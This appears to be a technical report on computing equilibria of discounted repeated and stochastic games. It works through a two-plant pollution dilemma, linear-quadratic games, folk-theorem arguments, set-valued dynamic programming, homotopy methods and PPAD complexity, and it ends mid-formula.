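# Computing equilibria of discounted repeated games with multi-agent reinforcement learning

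## The game, the discounted cost and what counts as a solution

In a repeated game, the same agents, also called players, face the same choice repeatedly, and each can react to what the others did before. The game is discounted if later costs count for less. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists pricing, advertising and fisheries among the applications of these games and the wider class of stochastic games. A solution is an equilibrium: a set of behaviours, one per agent, such that no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own behaviour.

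There is usually no formula for the equilibrium, and researchers believe there is no fast general algorithm for finding it either. They often approximate it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, records their costs and increasingly chooses those with lower costs. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning when several programs learn in the same game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) is a textbook on the field.

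For example, suppose two plants stand on the same river. In every period, each plant either treats its waste or dumps it, without knowing the other's choice. If both treat, each has a cost of 2. If both dump, each has a cost of 4. If only one dumps, its cost is 1 and the other plant's is 5. Whatever the other plant does, dumping lowers a plant's own cost by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 3. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is played once, both plants dump, although each would have half the cost if both treated.

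### The discounted cost

Write sₜ for the state of the game in period t, meaning whatever the agents can observe and react to, and aₜ for the joint action, the list of what every agent does in that period. Agent i pays a stage cost cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ). Its objective is to make the following sum as small as possible:

Jᵢ = E[ cᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ cᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² cᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the expectation E averages over randomness in the agents' choices and in how the state changes. The river example uses γ = 0.9, so a cost of 4 ten periods from now counts as about 1.4 today, and a cost of c in every period forever has a discounted total of c/(1 − γ), or 10c.

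Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, point out that γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each period. With γ = 0.9, the game has a one in ten chance of stopping after each period and lasts ten periods on average. The paper also multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ to put it on the scale of a single period, so a total of 40 becomes 4. Totals from two papers are directly comparable only if both or neither use this scaling.

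The other agents affect Jᵢ in two ways. Their current actions are part of aₜ, so they change the stage cost directly. Agent i's action today is also part of what they observe tomorrow, and their later actions may depend on it. A plant therefore can't work out its cost from its own behaviour alone. Treating in every period costs 20 if the neighbouring plant always treats and 50 if it always dumps. To know whether dumping today lowers its discounted cost, a plant has to forecast its neighbour's response, but the neighbour's sensible response depends on what it expects the first plant to do. Each agent has its own cost function, which depends on the others' choices, so solving the game requires finding an equilibrium rather than minimising a single function.

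### One agent's problem when the others stand still

A policy πᵢ is a rule that gives agent i's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent randomises. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and not on the date or the earlier history. The value Vᵢ(s) is agent i's expected discounted cost from state s onwards under a given set of policies. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the expected discounted cost of taking action aᵢ in state s now and following a specified policy afterwards.

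Suppose that all the other agents hold their policies π₋ᵢ fixed. From agent i's side they are then part of the scenery, like the weather, and what remains is a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent problem of reinforcement learning. Its solution satisfies the Bellman equation, which in costs reads

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[ cᵢ(s, a) + γ min Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ]

The expectation is over the others' actions, drawn from π₋ᵢ, and the next state s′, and the minimum is over the agent's own next action aᵢ′. An action's Q-value is its expected immediate cost plus the expected discounted cost of acting optimally from the next state onward. A best response is a policy that takes, in every state, an action with the lowest Q-value.

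The equation always has exactly one solution, as Fink (1964) proved in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* for costs and any number of players. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses at the values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size. Repeating this step therefore leads to the same values from any starting guess. At γ = 0.9, 44 repetitions cut an error to less than a hundredth of its size. Q-learning, the best-known learning rule, estimates the same Q-values from sampled play when the probabilities are unknown. These results hold only while the other players' policies stay fixed. When the neighbour changes its policy, the expectation in the equation changes and the old Q-values no longer apply.

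### Memory as a state

A stochastic game, or Markov game, has a set of states, a stage cost for each agent, and transition probabilities for the next state. The costs and transition probabilities depend on the current state and the agents' joint action. Fink's example is a market in which several firms compete period after period. The game they play in each period depends on the previous game, what they did in it, and chance.

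The river has no such physical state, since the costs are the same every period. But if each plant conditions its action only on what both did last period, the last joint action can serve as the state. There are four states, one for each combination of treating and dumping, and the plants' current joint action becomes the next state. The repeated game is then a stochastic game, and everything above applies to it. Usui and Ueda (2021) set up their analysis this way in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*.

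With two possible actions in each of four states, a plant has 16 deterministic policies. Two periods of memory would give it 16 states and 65,536 deterministic policies. The first period has no predecessor, so the modeller has to choose a starting state. For the river, the plants start as if both had just treated. The choice of starting state can double the cost of a policy, as the numbers below show.

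### Nash, subgame-perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, meaning that Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. This inequality compares costs from the starting state only, so a policy need not prescribe a best response in situations that never come up.

Tit-for-tat, the policy of doing whatever the other plant did last period, shows why this matters. If both plants use it and start from mutual treatment, each has a discounted cost of 20. A plant's best deviation is to dump once and then go back to treating, which raises its cost to 1 + 0.9·5 + 0.81·20 = 21.7, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the neighbour dumped last period by mistake. Under tit-for-tat, the plant dumps in return, while the neighbour copies the plant's last action and treats. The two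 then take turns dumping, and the plant that retaliated incurs costs of 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, a discounted total of about 28.9. If it had treated instead, its total would have been 20. The threat of retaliation sustains the equilibrium, but carrying it out raises the plant's own cost.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the policies to be mutual best responses after every possible history, including histories that equilibrium play never reaches, and tit-for-tat does not meet this requirement.

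A Markov perfect equilibrium consists of policies that depend only on the current state and are mutual best responses from every state. When the state is the last joint action, the policies must be best responses from all four combinations, regardless of how play reached them. If a plant's neighbour looks back only one period, the plant can't lower its discounted cost by using a longer memory. Earlier periods don't help it predict the neighbour, so the Bellman equation for the four states already gives the lowest-cost reply of any kind. For two periods of memory, *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) similarly observes that, with a suitable starting condition, such an equilibrium is subgame-perfect among all time-independent strategies with finite memory.

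Many economists use the term more strictly and include in the state only information that affects costs. Under that definition, the river has a single state because last period's actions don't affect costs, and dumping for ever is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. Reinforcement learning researchers usually allow any state the modeller chooses, including one that records past actions. This report uses the wider definition from here on.

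### Does an equilibrium exist?

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model and proved that a solution exists for two players when one's gain is the other's loss. Attia and Oliu-Barton restate the theorem: every such game with finitely many states and actions and a positive discount rate has a value, and both players have optimal stationary strategies. The value is unique, so a player's optimal strategies may differ but all have the same worth.

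Fink extended the existence result to any number of players with arbitrary costs, and let each player have its own discount factor. If every agent except i follows a fixed stationary policy, i faces a one-agent problem, and solving its Bellman equation gives all of i's best replies. Doing this for every agent maps each set of stationary policies to a collection of replies. This collection is convex, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between all mixtures of them. And if a sequence of policies converges, any limit of best replies to them is a best reply to the limiting policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of policies is among the replies to itself, which makes it an equilibrium in stationary policies.

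The guaranteed equilibrium may need randomised policies. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute it, because Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists without locating it. Outside the zero-sum case, a game can also have several equilibria with different costs.

### Three equilibria on the river

Usui and Ueda tested all 16 deterministic policies for the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory. Each policy implies which of two Q-values is better in each of the four states. For each policy, they assumed that both players use it, which reduces the Bellman equation to a set of linear equations. They then solved these equations and checked whether the resulting Q-values have the implied ordering. Three policies pass this check over a range of discount factors. Tit-for-tat passes only when Q-values are exactly tied, which in the river game occurs at γ = 1/3. Bertrand, Duque and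 colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list the same three policies and note that all are subgame-perfect.

A policy is a best response if no single departure from it, followed by a return to it, lowers the discounted cost from any state. This standard result, called the one-deviation principle, keeps the derivations short, and Bertrand and colleagues use it in their proofs.

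**Always dump** is an equilibrium for every γ. The neighbour dumps whatever happens, so treating would add 1 to a plant's cost now and change nothing later. With γ = 0.9, each plant's discounted cost is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

**Grim trigger.** Treat if both plants treated last period, otherwise dump. From the agreed start both treat for ever and each pays 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A plant that dumps pays 1 instead of 2 now, and from the next period on it pays 4 instead of 2, for ever. Treating is at least as cheap if

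2/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 4γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 2 ≤ 1 + 3γ, so γ ≥ 1/3. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 37 with the departure and 20 without it. In the other three states, the neighbour will dump from now on, so the best reply is to dump too.

**Win-stay, lose-shift.** Treat if both plants did the same thing last period, dump if they did different things. The name comes from an equivalent description: a plant that paid 1 or 2 repeats its action, and a plant that paid 4 or 5 switches. Bertrand and colleagues call the policy Pavlov. From the agreed start both plants again treat for ever and pay 20. Suppose that one of them dumps. It pays 1; the actions now differ, so both dump in the next period and pay 4; after that the actions match and both go back to treating. The departure and the policy lead to the same costs from the third period on, which leaves only two periods to compare:

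2 + 2γ ≤ 1 + 4γ

Hence γ ≥ 1/2. The punishment is shorter than under grim trigger, so the threshold is higher and the agents must be more patient. The dumper gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow only, whereas under grim trigger it would lose 2 in every later period.

The states off the path need checking too. After a mismatch the neighbour will dump. If the plant also dumps, it pays 4 now and mutual treatment resumes in the next period, for a total of 4 + 0.9·20 = 22. If it treats, it pays 5 now and causes another mismatch, so it faces the same 22 one period later, for a total of 5 + 0.9·22 = 24.8. Dumping is therefore better, so carrying out the punishment is in the plant's interest, unlike under tit-for-tat. After mutual dumping the neighbour will treat, so the calculation is the same as after mutual treatment. Treating costs 20 in total and dumping costs 1 + 0.9·22 = 20.8, so treating is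 better.

The same calculation gives the Q-values of all three equilibria at γ = 0.9. In each cell, the action that the policy prescribes has the lower Q-value.

| Last period | Always dump | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both treated | treat 41, dump 40 | treat 20, dump 37 | treat 20, dump 20.8 |
| One dumped alone | treat 41, dump 40 | treat 41, dump 40 | treat 24.8, dump 22 |
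| Both dumped | treat 41, dump 40 | treat 41, dump 40 | treat 20, dump 20.8 |

The table shows that under win-stay, lose-shift the right action after mutual treatment beats the wrong one by only 0.8, about 4 per cent of the total, so small errors in estimates from simulated play can flip the choice. The margin under grim trigger is 17, but from any other state that strategy has a cost of 40 and is indistinguishable from always dumping. If two plants started from mutual dumping, their play would never reveal that they were using grim trigger, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift they would treat in the first period.

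Both cooperative equilibria also depend on the game having no known last period. If it had one, both plants would dump in that period regardless of what had happened before. Since their choices in the second-to-last period could not change this, they would dump then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier period. The constant chance of stopping that γ represents does not cause this problem, because the future looks the same in every period.

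The list of three is complete only if both plants use the same deterministic policy with one period of memory. Randomised policies, longer memories and different policies for the two plants can add more equilibria. The river already has equilibria whose costs differ by a factor of two, and Bertrand and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that one has to ask which equilibrium a learning process converges to, as well as whether it converges to one.

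### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) lets agents coordinate their policies through a shared random signal instead of choosing them separately. A mediator draws a policy for each agent from a joint distribution σ that everyone knows, then tells each agent its own policy. Before hearing it, each agent decides whether to follow the mediator or commit to a policy of its own while the others follow. The distribution σ is a CCE if no agent can lower its average cost by committing to its own policy: for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′, the average of Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) under σ is no larger than the average of Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

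Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the mediator has nothing to coordinate, but not every CCE is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the mediator in the river game tosses a coin and tells both plants to use grim trigger if it lands heads, or to treat in every period no matter what if it lands tails. A plant that follows the mediator has a cost of 20 either way. A plant that ignores the mediator and always dumps has a cost of 37 on heads and 10 on tails, which averages 23.5, and waiting before starting to dump never brings the average below 20. The coin toss is therefore a CCE, but only because the plants must commit before they hear their instructions. A plant told to treat no matter what would know that its neighbour had been told the same, and could cut its cost from 20 to 10 by dumping from then on.

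In the single-period game, the extra freedom adds no equilibria. Dumping saves a plant 1 whatever its neighbour does, so a plant would leave any arrangement that gave it any chance of having to treat. The only CCE is therefore for both to dump.

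## Checking first whether a formula or an exact solver will do

Learning an equilibrium from simulated play takes many periods and leaves sampling error. A modeller who knows the costs and the transition probabilities can sometimes avoid simulation. A few games have a formula for the equilibrium, and many small ones can be solved with an exact solver or by enumeration, which may also find equilibria that a learning run would never reach.

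### The linear-quadratic game

In the best-known games with a formula, called linear-quadratic games, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the costs are quadratic. Suppose the two plants now adjust a pollution level instead of choosing between treating and dumping, and let x be the level's deviation from a target. Plant i changes x by uᵢ, so x′ = x + u₁ + u₂, and its cost in each period is x² + uᵢ². The deviation adds to both plants' costs, but each plant's adjustment adds only to its own. The discount factor is again 0.9. If the plants use policies of the form uᵢ = −kᵢx, the unknowns are k₁ and k₂, the shares of the deviation that each plant removes per period.

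Suppose first that plant 2 does nothing. Guess that plant 1's lowest discounted cost from x is Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation is then

Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + γP(x + u)² ]

Write y for γP. The bracket is lowest where u + y(x + u) = 0, so u = −yx/(1 + y) and k = y/(1 + y). Putting this back gives P = 1 + y/(1 + y). The right-hand side is again a multiple of x², so the guess was sound, and since P = y/0.9, what remains is a quadratic:

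y² − 0.8y − 0.9 = 0

Its positive root is y ≈ 1.430. The plant removes k ≈ 0.588 of the deviation each period, and its total loss is 1.588x₀², where x₀ is the starting deviation.

Now let both plants act. If plant 2 uses k₂, plant 1 faces x′ = (1 − k₂)x + u₁, and the same steps give

k₁ = y(1 − k₂)/(1 + y) and P = 1 + y(1 − k₂)²/(1 + y)

Plant 1's best response still has a formula, but the formula contains k₂, and plant 2's contains k₁. In a symmetric equilibrium the two are equal, so k = y/(1 + 2y) and 1 − k = (1 + y)/(1 + 2y). Substituting into the expression for P and clearing the fractions leaves a cubic:

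4y³ − 0.5y² − 3.5y − 0.9 = 0

Only one root is positive, y ≈ 1.103. Each plant uses k ≈ 0.344 and pays 1.226x₀².

A planner who minimises the plants' summed cost would give both the same u, because an equal split of any total effort has the lowest sum of squares. If Wx² is the cost per plant and z = γW, the planner minimises x² + u² + z(x + 2u)². This gives k = 2z/(1 + 4z) and W = 1 + z/(1 + 4z), hence

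4z² − 3.5z − 0.9 = 0

with z ≈ 1.083, k ≈ 0.406 and a cost of 1.203x₀² per plant. The equation is a quadratic again, because there is only one minimisation.

In equilibrium the plants do too little, and each plant's cost is about 2 per cent higher than under the planner. But the planner's solution is not an equilibrium. If plant 2 uses the planner's 0.406, plant 1's best response is about 0.306, which lowers its own cost to 1.182x₀² and raises plant 2's to 1.259x₀².

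### Coupled Riccati equations

The general linear-quadratic game has a vector x as its state, with x′ = Ax + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N, and agent i pays xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ in each period. Agent i's policy is uᵢ = −Kᵢx and its discounted cost is xᵀPᵢx. Write A₋ᵢ for the dynamics that agent i faces once the others have acted, that is, A minus the sum of BⱼKⱼ over all the other agents j. An equilibrium then has to satisfy, for every agent at once,

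Kᵢ = γ(Rᵢ + γBᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + γA₋ᵢᵀPᵢ(A₋ᵢ − BᵢKᵢ)

With one agent, A₋ᵢ is A, and this is the Riccati equation of control theory, which under standard assumptions has exactly one solution that gives nonnegative costs. With several agents, each agent's equation contains the other agents' unknown K's through A₋ᵢ, so the equations have to be solved together.

The example was easy because the agents are identical. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) derives a cubic for any number of identical agents and a one-dimensional state, and proves that it always has exactly one root that is a stabilising symmetric equilibrium. For the two plants, the cubic is 1.8k³ − 2.7k² − 1.9k + 0.9 = 0 in the notation used here, and that root is k ≈ 0.344. When the agents differ, the degree grows quickly with their number. *The Solution Set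 of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* (Engwerda, 1999) reduces the continuous-time equations for N agents and a one-dimensional state to a single polynomial of degree 2ᴺ. For three agents the degree is 8, and there is no general formula for the roots of polynomials above degree four.

### How many solutions there are

The two plants can also show where extra equilibria come from. Let the deviation grow or shrink by itself, so that x′ = ax + u₁ + u₂ with a positive, and write c = a − k₁ − k₂ for the factor by which x changes per period when both plants act. Plant i's cost is (1 + kᵢ²)/(1 − γc²) times x₀², and setting its derivative to zero gives

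γck² − (1 − γc²)k + γc = 0

The same quadratic applies to both plants, and its two roots multiply to 1. Either both plants use the same root, which gives the symmetric equilibrium, or each uses a different one. In the asymmetric case the sum of the roots implies a = 1/(γc), and the roots are real and distinct only if a exceeds 1 + √(1 + 1/γ), about 2.45. The game therefore has one linear equilibrium when a = 1 and three when a = 3. In one of the three, both plants use k ≈ 1.28 and each incurs a loss of 3.20x₀². In the other two, one plant uses 2.17 and incurs a loss of 6.51x₀², while its neighbour uses 0.46 and incurs 1.38x₀². These asymmetric equilibria exist because an uncorrected deviation triples every period, so at least one plant has to correct it, and when one corrects it strongly the other has little reason to.

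Engwerda found that a continuous-time game with N agents has between one and 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria. The number does not always rise steadily with a. In one three-agent example, it goes from one to three, back to one, and then up again. In *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games*, Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024) extended the analysis to discrete time without discounting. They proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if |a| < 1 and no agent benefits from a large state, and that there are 2ᴺ − 1 if |a| is large enough. Discounting has the same effect on these equations as replacing a by a√γ. In the plants' game, this changes a from 1 to 0.949, so the game would keep a single linear equilibrium however many plants joined.

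Cavalagli and colleagues also counted equilibria numerically. Their seven-agent games had from 1 to 127, depending on the cost weights, with the most when the agents were alike. Their general formula for the threshold on a agrees with the 2.45 above, but for larger N it rests partly on an assumption about the number of roots, which they support numerically but do not prove. They also warn that in discounted games the cost can be finite even though the state grows, as long as the state grows by less than a factor of 1/√γ per period. A solver that checks only for finite costs may therefore return an equilibrium under which the state slowly grows without bound.

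Much less is known when the state has several dimensions. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) knew of no general condition for a unique equilibrium in this case, and showed in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that gradient learning may fail to reach the equilibrium even when it starts nearby.

### Solving a finite horizon instead

One way to avoid the coupled equations is to assume the game ends after T periods, solve it backwards from the end, and let T grow. With one period left, no plant makes an effort, so P = 1. Applying the two-plant formula repeatedly from there gives 1.218, 1.2255 and 1.2257, and the last value matches the equilibrium to four decimals. For a single agent, this procedure always converges to the right answer, whatever cost is assigned to the final state.

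*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) shows that with several agents the backward recursion may not converge, and that when it does, the equilibrium it reaches can depend on the final cost. The paper treats the recursion as a dynamical system and proves that its fixed points are exactly the stationary linear equilibria of the infinite-horizon game. In a two-agent game with a = 5 and three equilibria, the recursion converged for all of the million combinations of final costs tried, but only ever to two of the equilibria, because the third is unstable under the recursion. In randomly generated games with more state dimensions, it sometimes entered a cycle and sometimes stayed bounded without settling into any pattern. In one such game, gradient descent found an equilibrium that the recursion never approached.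 A cycle gives an equilibrium in which the policies change periodically, but using only one of those policies at every step can destabilise the system. The agents in these games minimise long-run average cost, but the rescaling by √γ gives the same recursion for a discounted game.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, give inequalities on the matrices under which the recursion converges geometrically from a zero final cost. Roughly, the state must shrink on its own and the agents' influence on it must be weak. In one range of parameters, each further period multiplies the error bound by 0.64. However, the inequalities don't guarantee a unique equilibrium. One of the paper's four-agent examples satisfies them but has infinitely many equilibria once each agent has its own non-zero target, and the recursion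 converges to one of them. A modeller who uses a finite horizon should therefore vary the final cost and the horizon to see whether the answer changes.

### The folk theorem

All these counts cover only policies that depend on the current x alone. If the plants can also remember their past actions, the game with a = 1 has infinitely many equilibria. They can agree on any k between 0.344 and about 0.354 and threaten to return to 0.344 permanently if any plant uses a smaller k than agreed. At the upper end, each plant's cost is 1.219x₀² instead of 1.226x₀². They can't reach the planner's 0.406 this way, because x shrinks so quickly that little future cost remains to use as a threat.

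Threats are much stronger when the stage costs stay the same forever, as in the river game of treating and dumping. Costs here are discounted costs multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes them averages per period. A plant can always hold its average cost to 4 by dumping, so it pays at most 4 in any equilibrium. The folk theorem gives the converse. If some mixture of joint actions produces a pair of average costs, and each agent's cost is below the level it can guarantee itself, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium has those costs when γ is close enough to 1. With three or more agents, the theorem needs a mild extra condition. In the river game, these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners (2, 2), (4/3, 4), (4, 4/3) and (4, 4).

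The proof idea takes one line of algebra here. Choose any path of joint actions and let both plants dump for ever if anyone leaves it. Leaving the path by dumping saves a plant 1 today, whatever its neighbour does, and raises its average cost from tomorrow on from w to 4. It is not worth it if

(1 − γ)·1 ≤ γ(4 − w)

At γ = 0.9 this means w ≤ 3.89. Every path on which both plants' remaining average cost stays below that is an equilibrium path. For example, the plants may take turns dumping, which costs one of them 2.89 on average and the other 3.11, depending on who starts. They may also both treat in every period except the tenth, when plant 1 dumps alone. Moving that exception to the eleventh period, or any later one, gives another equilibrium path, so there are infinitely many. If γ is below 1/4, no plant ever treats in any equilibrium, because even a fall in its future average cost from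 4 to 1 would not make up for the 1 that treating costs today. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of continuous-time games, in which the equilibrium is unique if discounting is strong enough relative to the agents' influence on each other.

*A Distributed Algorithm to Obtain Repeated Games Equilibria With Discounting* (Parras and Zazo, 2020) uses the general form of this inequality to find one good equilibrium with little computation. The agents sample joint actions, tell each other which ones satisfy the inequality for them, keep those that satisfy it for everyone, and then discard any that are worse for every agent than another they kept. This works because the punishment is an equilibrium of the single-period game, so carrying it out is in everyone's interest. Other punishments may not be credible,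 as tit-for-tat showed. Finding every equilibrium therefore requires finding every credible punishment, each of which is itself an equilibrium.

### Computing the set of equilibrium costs

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti resolved this circularity by applying the Bellman equation to sets. Their method solves for the whole set of average costs that equilibria can deliver, whereas ordinary dynamic programming solves for one number per state, the lowest cost from there on. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) presents the computation in terms of rewards, and the version below restates it in terms of costs.

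1. Start with a set W that is certainly too large. For the river, take the square in which both plants' average costs lie between 1 and 5.
2. Pick a joint action a for today and a point w in W as a promise of average costs from tomorrow on. Agent i's cost is then (1 − γ)cᵢ(a) + γwᵢ.
3. Work out agent i's best departure: the lowest stage cost it can get today against the others' actions, followed by the highest cost for i found anywhere in W. Drop the combination of a and w if any agent would gain by departing.
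4. Collect the costs of all the surviving combinations in a new set, put it in place of W, and repeat until the set stops shrinking.

The largest set that reproduces itself under these steps is exactly the set of costs of subgame-perfect equilibria without randomisation. In the river example, the harshest punishment falls from 5 to 4.9, then to 4.81, and continues towards 4, because a plant that dumps never pays more than 4 today. As the punishment weakens, fewer promises can support treatment, and in the end only promises of at most 3.89 can.

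A computer can't store an arbitrary set of points, so Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin kept W convex and described it by a finite number of straight boundaries. Each iteration then becomes a batch of linear programs. Burkov and Chaib-draa list four limitations of this method. The single-period game must have an equilibrium in pure actions, the method finds only equilibria in pure actions, it doesn't produce policies that a finite machine can execute to a given precision, and the agents need a shared random signal to reach the points that convexity adds. Burkov and Chaib-draa's algorithm instead covers W with cubes. It discards each cube that no combination of action and promise supports, and when there are none left to discard, it splits all the remaining cubes. It also gives the policies as finite automata. One version allows randomised actions, but its central program is linear only for two agents,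 and it may miss some of the randomised equilibria.

Stochastic games need one such set for every state. Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games*, average the sets of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, then discount the result and add the current payoff. They do this for each joint action, pool the results, and remove what is not an equilibrium. The exact version of this procedure, by Murray and Gordon, may need infinitely many repetitions and sets with more and more corners. Mac Dermed and Isbell stop when no set shrinks by more than ε, and they round every set outwards to a fixed collection of flat faces, because rounding inwards could delete a promise that some equilibrium relies on. No agent can gain more than ε/(1 − γ) by deviating from the resulting strategies, which is 10ε at γ = 0.9. The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, but the agents must be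 able to communicate, and the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

Homotopy methods look for a single equilibrium in stationary policies. They start from a problem whose solution is obvious and track the solution as they gradually deform that problem into the real one. A common choice is to let the agents make mistakes, so that each takes an action with probability proportional to exp(−λQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and lower values are better. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, the agents increasingly favour actions with lower Q-values, and in the limit they play best responses. At each step the solver predicts the probabilities a little further along the path, then corrects them until the equilibrium equations hold again. The path can double back, with λ falling for a while before it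 rises again, so the solver has to follow the path instead of simply increasing λ.

On the river with one period of memory, this path can be worked out by hand. At λ = 0 the plants ignore the past. If they ignore it from tomorrow on, dumping today saves exactly 1 in every state, so today's probabilities don't depend on the past either. For every λ, each plant therefore dumps with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) in all four states. The path ends at always dump, with a discounted cost of 40, and doesn't include the two equilibria with a cost of 20. A solver that started elsewhere might find them, but a homotopy doesn't reveal that they exist.

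Variants of the method exist for several kinds of games. Cao, Dang and Xiao published one in 2022 for subgame-perfect equilibria in stationary strategies of robust stochastic games, where the agents are unsure of the model. *More on homotopy continuation method and discounted zero-sum stochastic game* (2022) treats zero-sum games in which each player's action contributes additively to the reward and the transition. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses a version of the exp(−λQ) rule to select an equilibrium that is robust to small mistakes. None of these paths can be short in every game, since *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* shows that the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a single-period game.

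### Which method to try

Enumeration is the simplest option for a small game with known costs. In the river game, each plant has 16 deterministic policies, which makes 256 pairs. Instead of testing every pair, one can compute the best response to each of the 16 policies and check which policies are best responses to each other. At γ = 0.9, only the three equilibria already derived pass this check, so letting the plants use different policies adds none. Taking turns isn't among them because one period of memory can't sustain it. A plant under punishment would treat once, and its neighbour would respond as if this were the normal rotation.

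With two periods of memory there are 65,536 best-response problems, each with 16 states, which a computer can still solve easily. With three there are 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to enumerate. Pricing studies often let two firms choose among 15 prices and remember both of last period's prices. That makes 225 states and 15²²⁵ policies per firm, a number with 265 digits.

| Game | Method | What it finds | Where it gives out |
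| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear dynamics, quadratic costs | Coupled Riccati equations | One linear equilibrium, or all of them if the state is one-dimensional | All equilibria: about 2ᴺ equations, so 128 for 7 agents and a million for 20. One equilibrium: when the recursion cycles or wanders |
| Two agents with opposite interests | Shapley's iteration, with a linear program in each state | The value and optimal policies | Only when the states are too many to list |
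| Few states and actions | Enumeration | All deterministic equilibria with the chosen memory | Beyond some millions of policies per agent |
| Repeated game, two or three agents | Set-valued dynamic programming | All equilibrium costs, to a chosen precision | 256 steps per axis make up to 65,536 cubes for two agents and 4.3 billion for four |
| Finite stochastic game | Homotopy | One stationary equilibrium | When the equations for all action probabilities become too large to solve repeatedly |

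A homotopy can handle much larger games than enumeration can, because it is limited by the size of its system of equations rather than by the number of policies. The pricing game with 225 states has 2 × 225 × 15 = 6,750 action probabilities, and ordinary linear algebra can handle a system of that size, so a modeller who needs just one equilibrium could try a homotopy before reinforcement learning. *A numerical algorithm to find all feedback Nash equilibria* gives a method that finds every equilibrium in the linear-quadratic case, but the method uses a matrix whose size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

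Learning is the better choice if the modeller has only a simulator and not the transition probabilities, or if there are too many states to list. If there are many similar agents, the modeller can also replace the others with their average. Learning is also the right tool for finding which equilibrium learning agents would reach, because an exact solver can't determine that. Even then, it is worth testing the code first on a game whose solution has a formula. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) does this with a two-agent zero-sum linear-quadratic game at γ = 0.9. It restricts the actions to a grid that contains the exact solution, then measures how far the average value over the learning run is from the known value.

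## Choosing which kind of equilibrium to ask for

A modeller approximating an equilibrium must also choose which kind to look for. Some kinds take far more computation than others, and those that take less usually need something extra, such as a clock, a shared random signal or agents who make mistakes.

Computer scientists measure how hard an equilibrium is to compute by how the running time grows with the size of the game, meaning the length of a full list of its states, actions, costs and transition probabilities. They consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds a stationary equilibrium in every game, and the main evidence that none exists involves a class of problems called PPAD.

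### PPAD and the end of the line

PPAD consists of the problems that can be translated into a search problem called End of the Line. The search takes place in a graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph contains only separate paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The graph is too big to list, but a short program computes the successor and predecessor of any vertex. Vertex 0 has an arrow going out and none coming in, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path begins or ends. One must exist because the path from vertex 0 has to end somewhere. Following that path can take almost 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every graph.

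The link to equilibria is a fixed-point problem. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* adapts a map that Nash used for single-period games. For each agent, state s and action a, let g(s, a) be the amount the agent would save by always taking a in s and otherwise keeping its policy, or zero if it would save nothing. The map then changes the agent's probabilities to

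π′(a | s) = (π(a | s) + g(s, a)) / (1 + Σ_b g(s, b))

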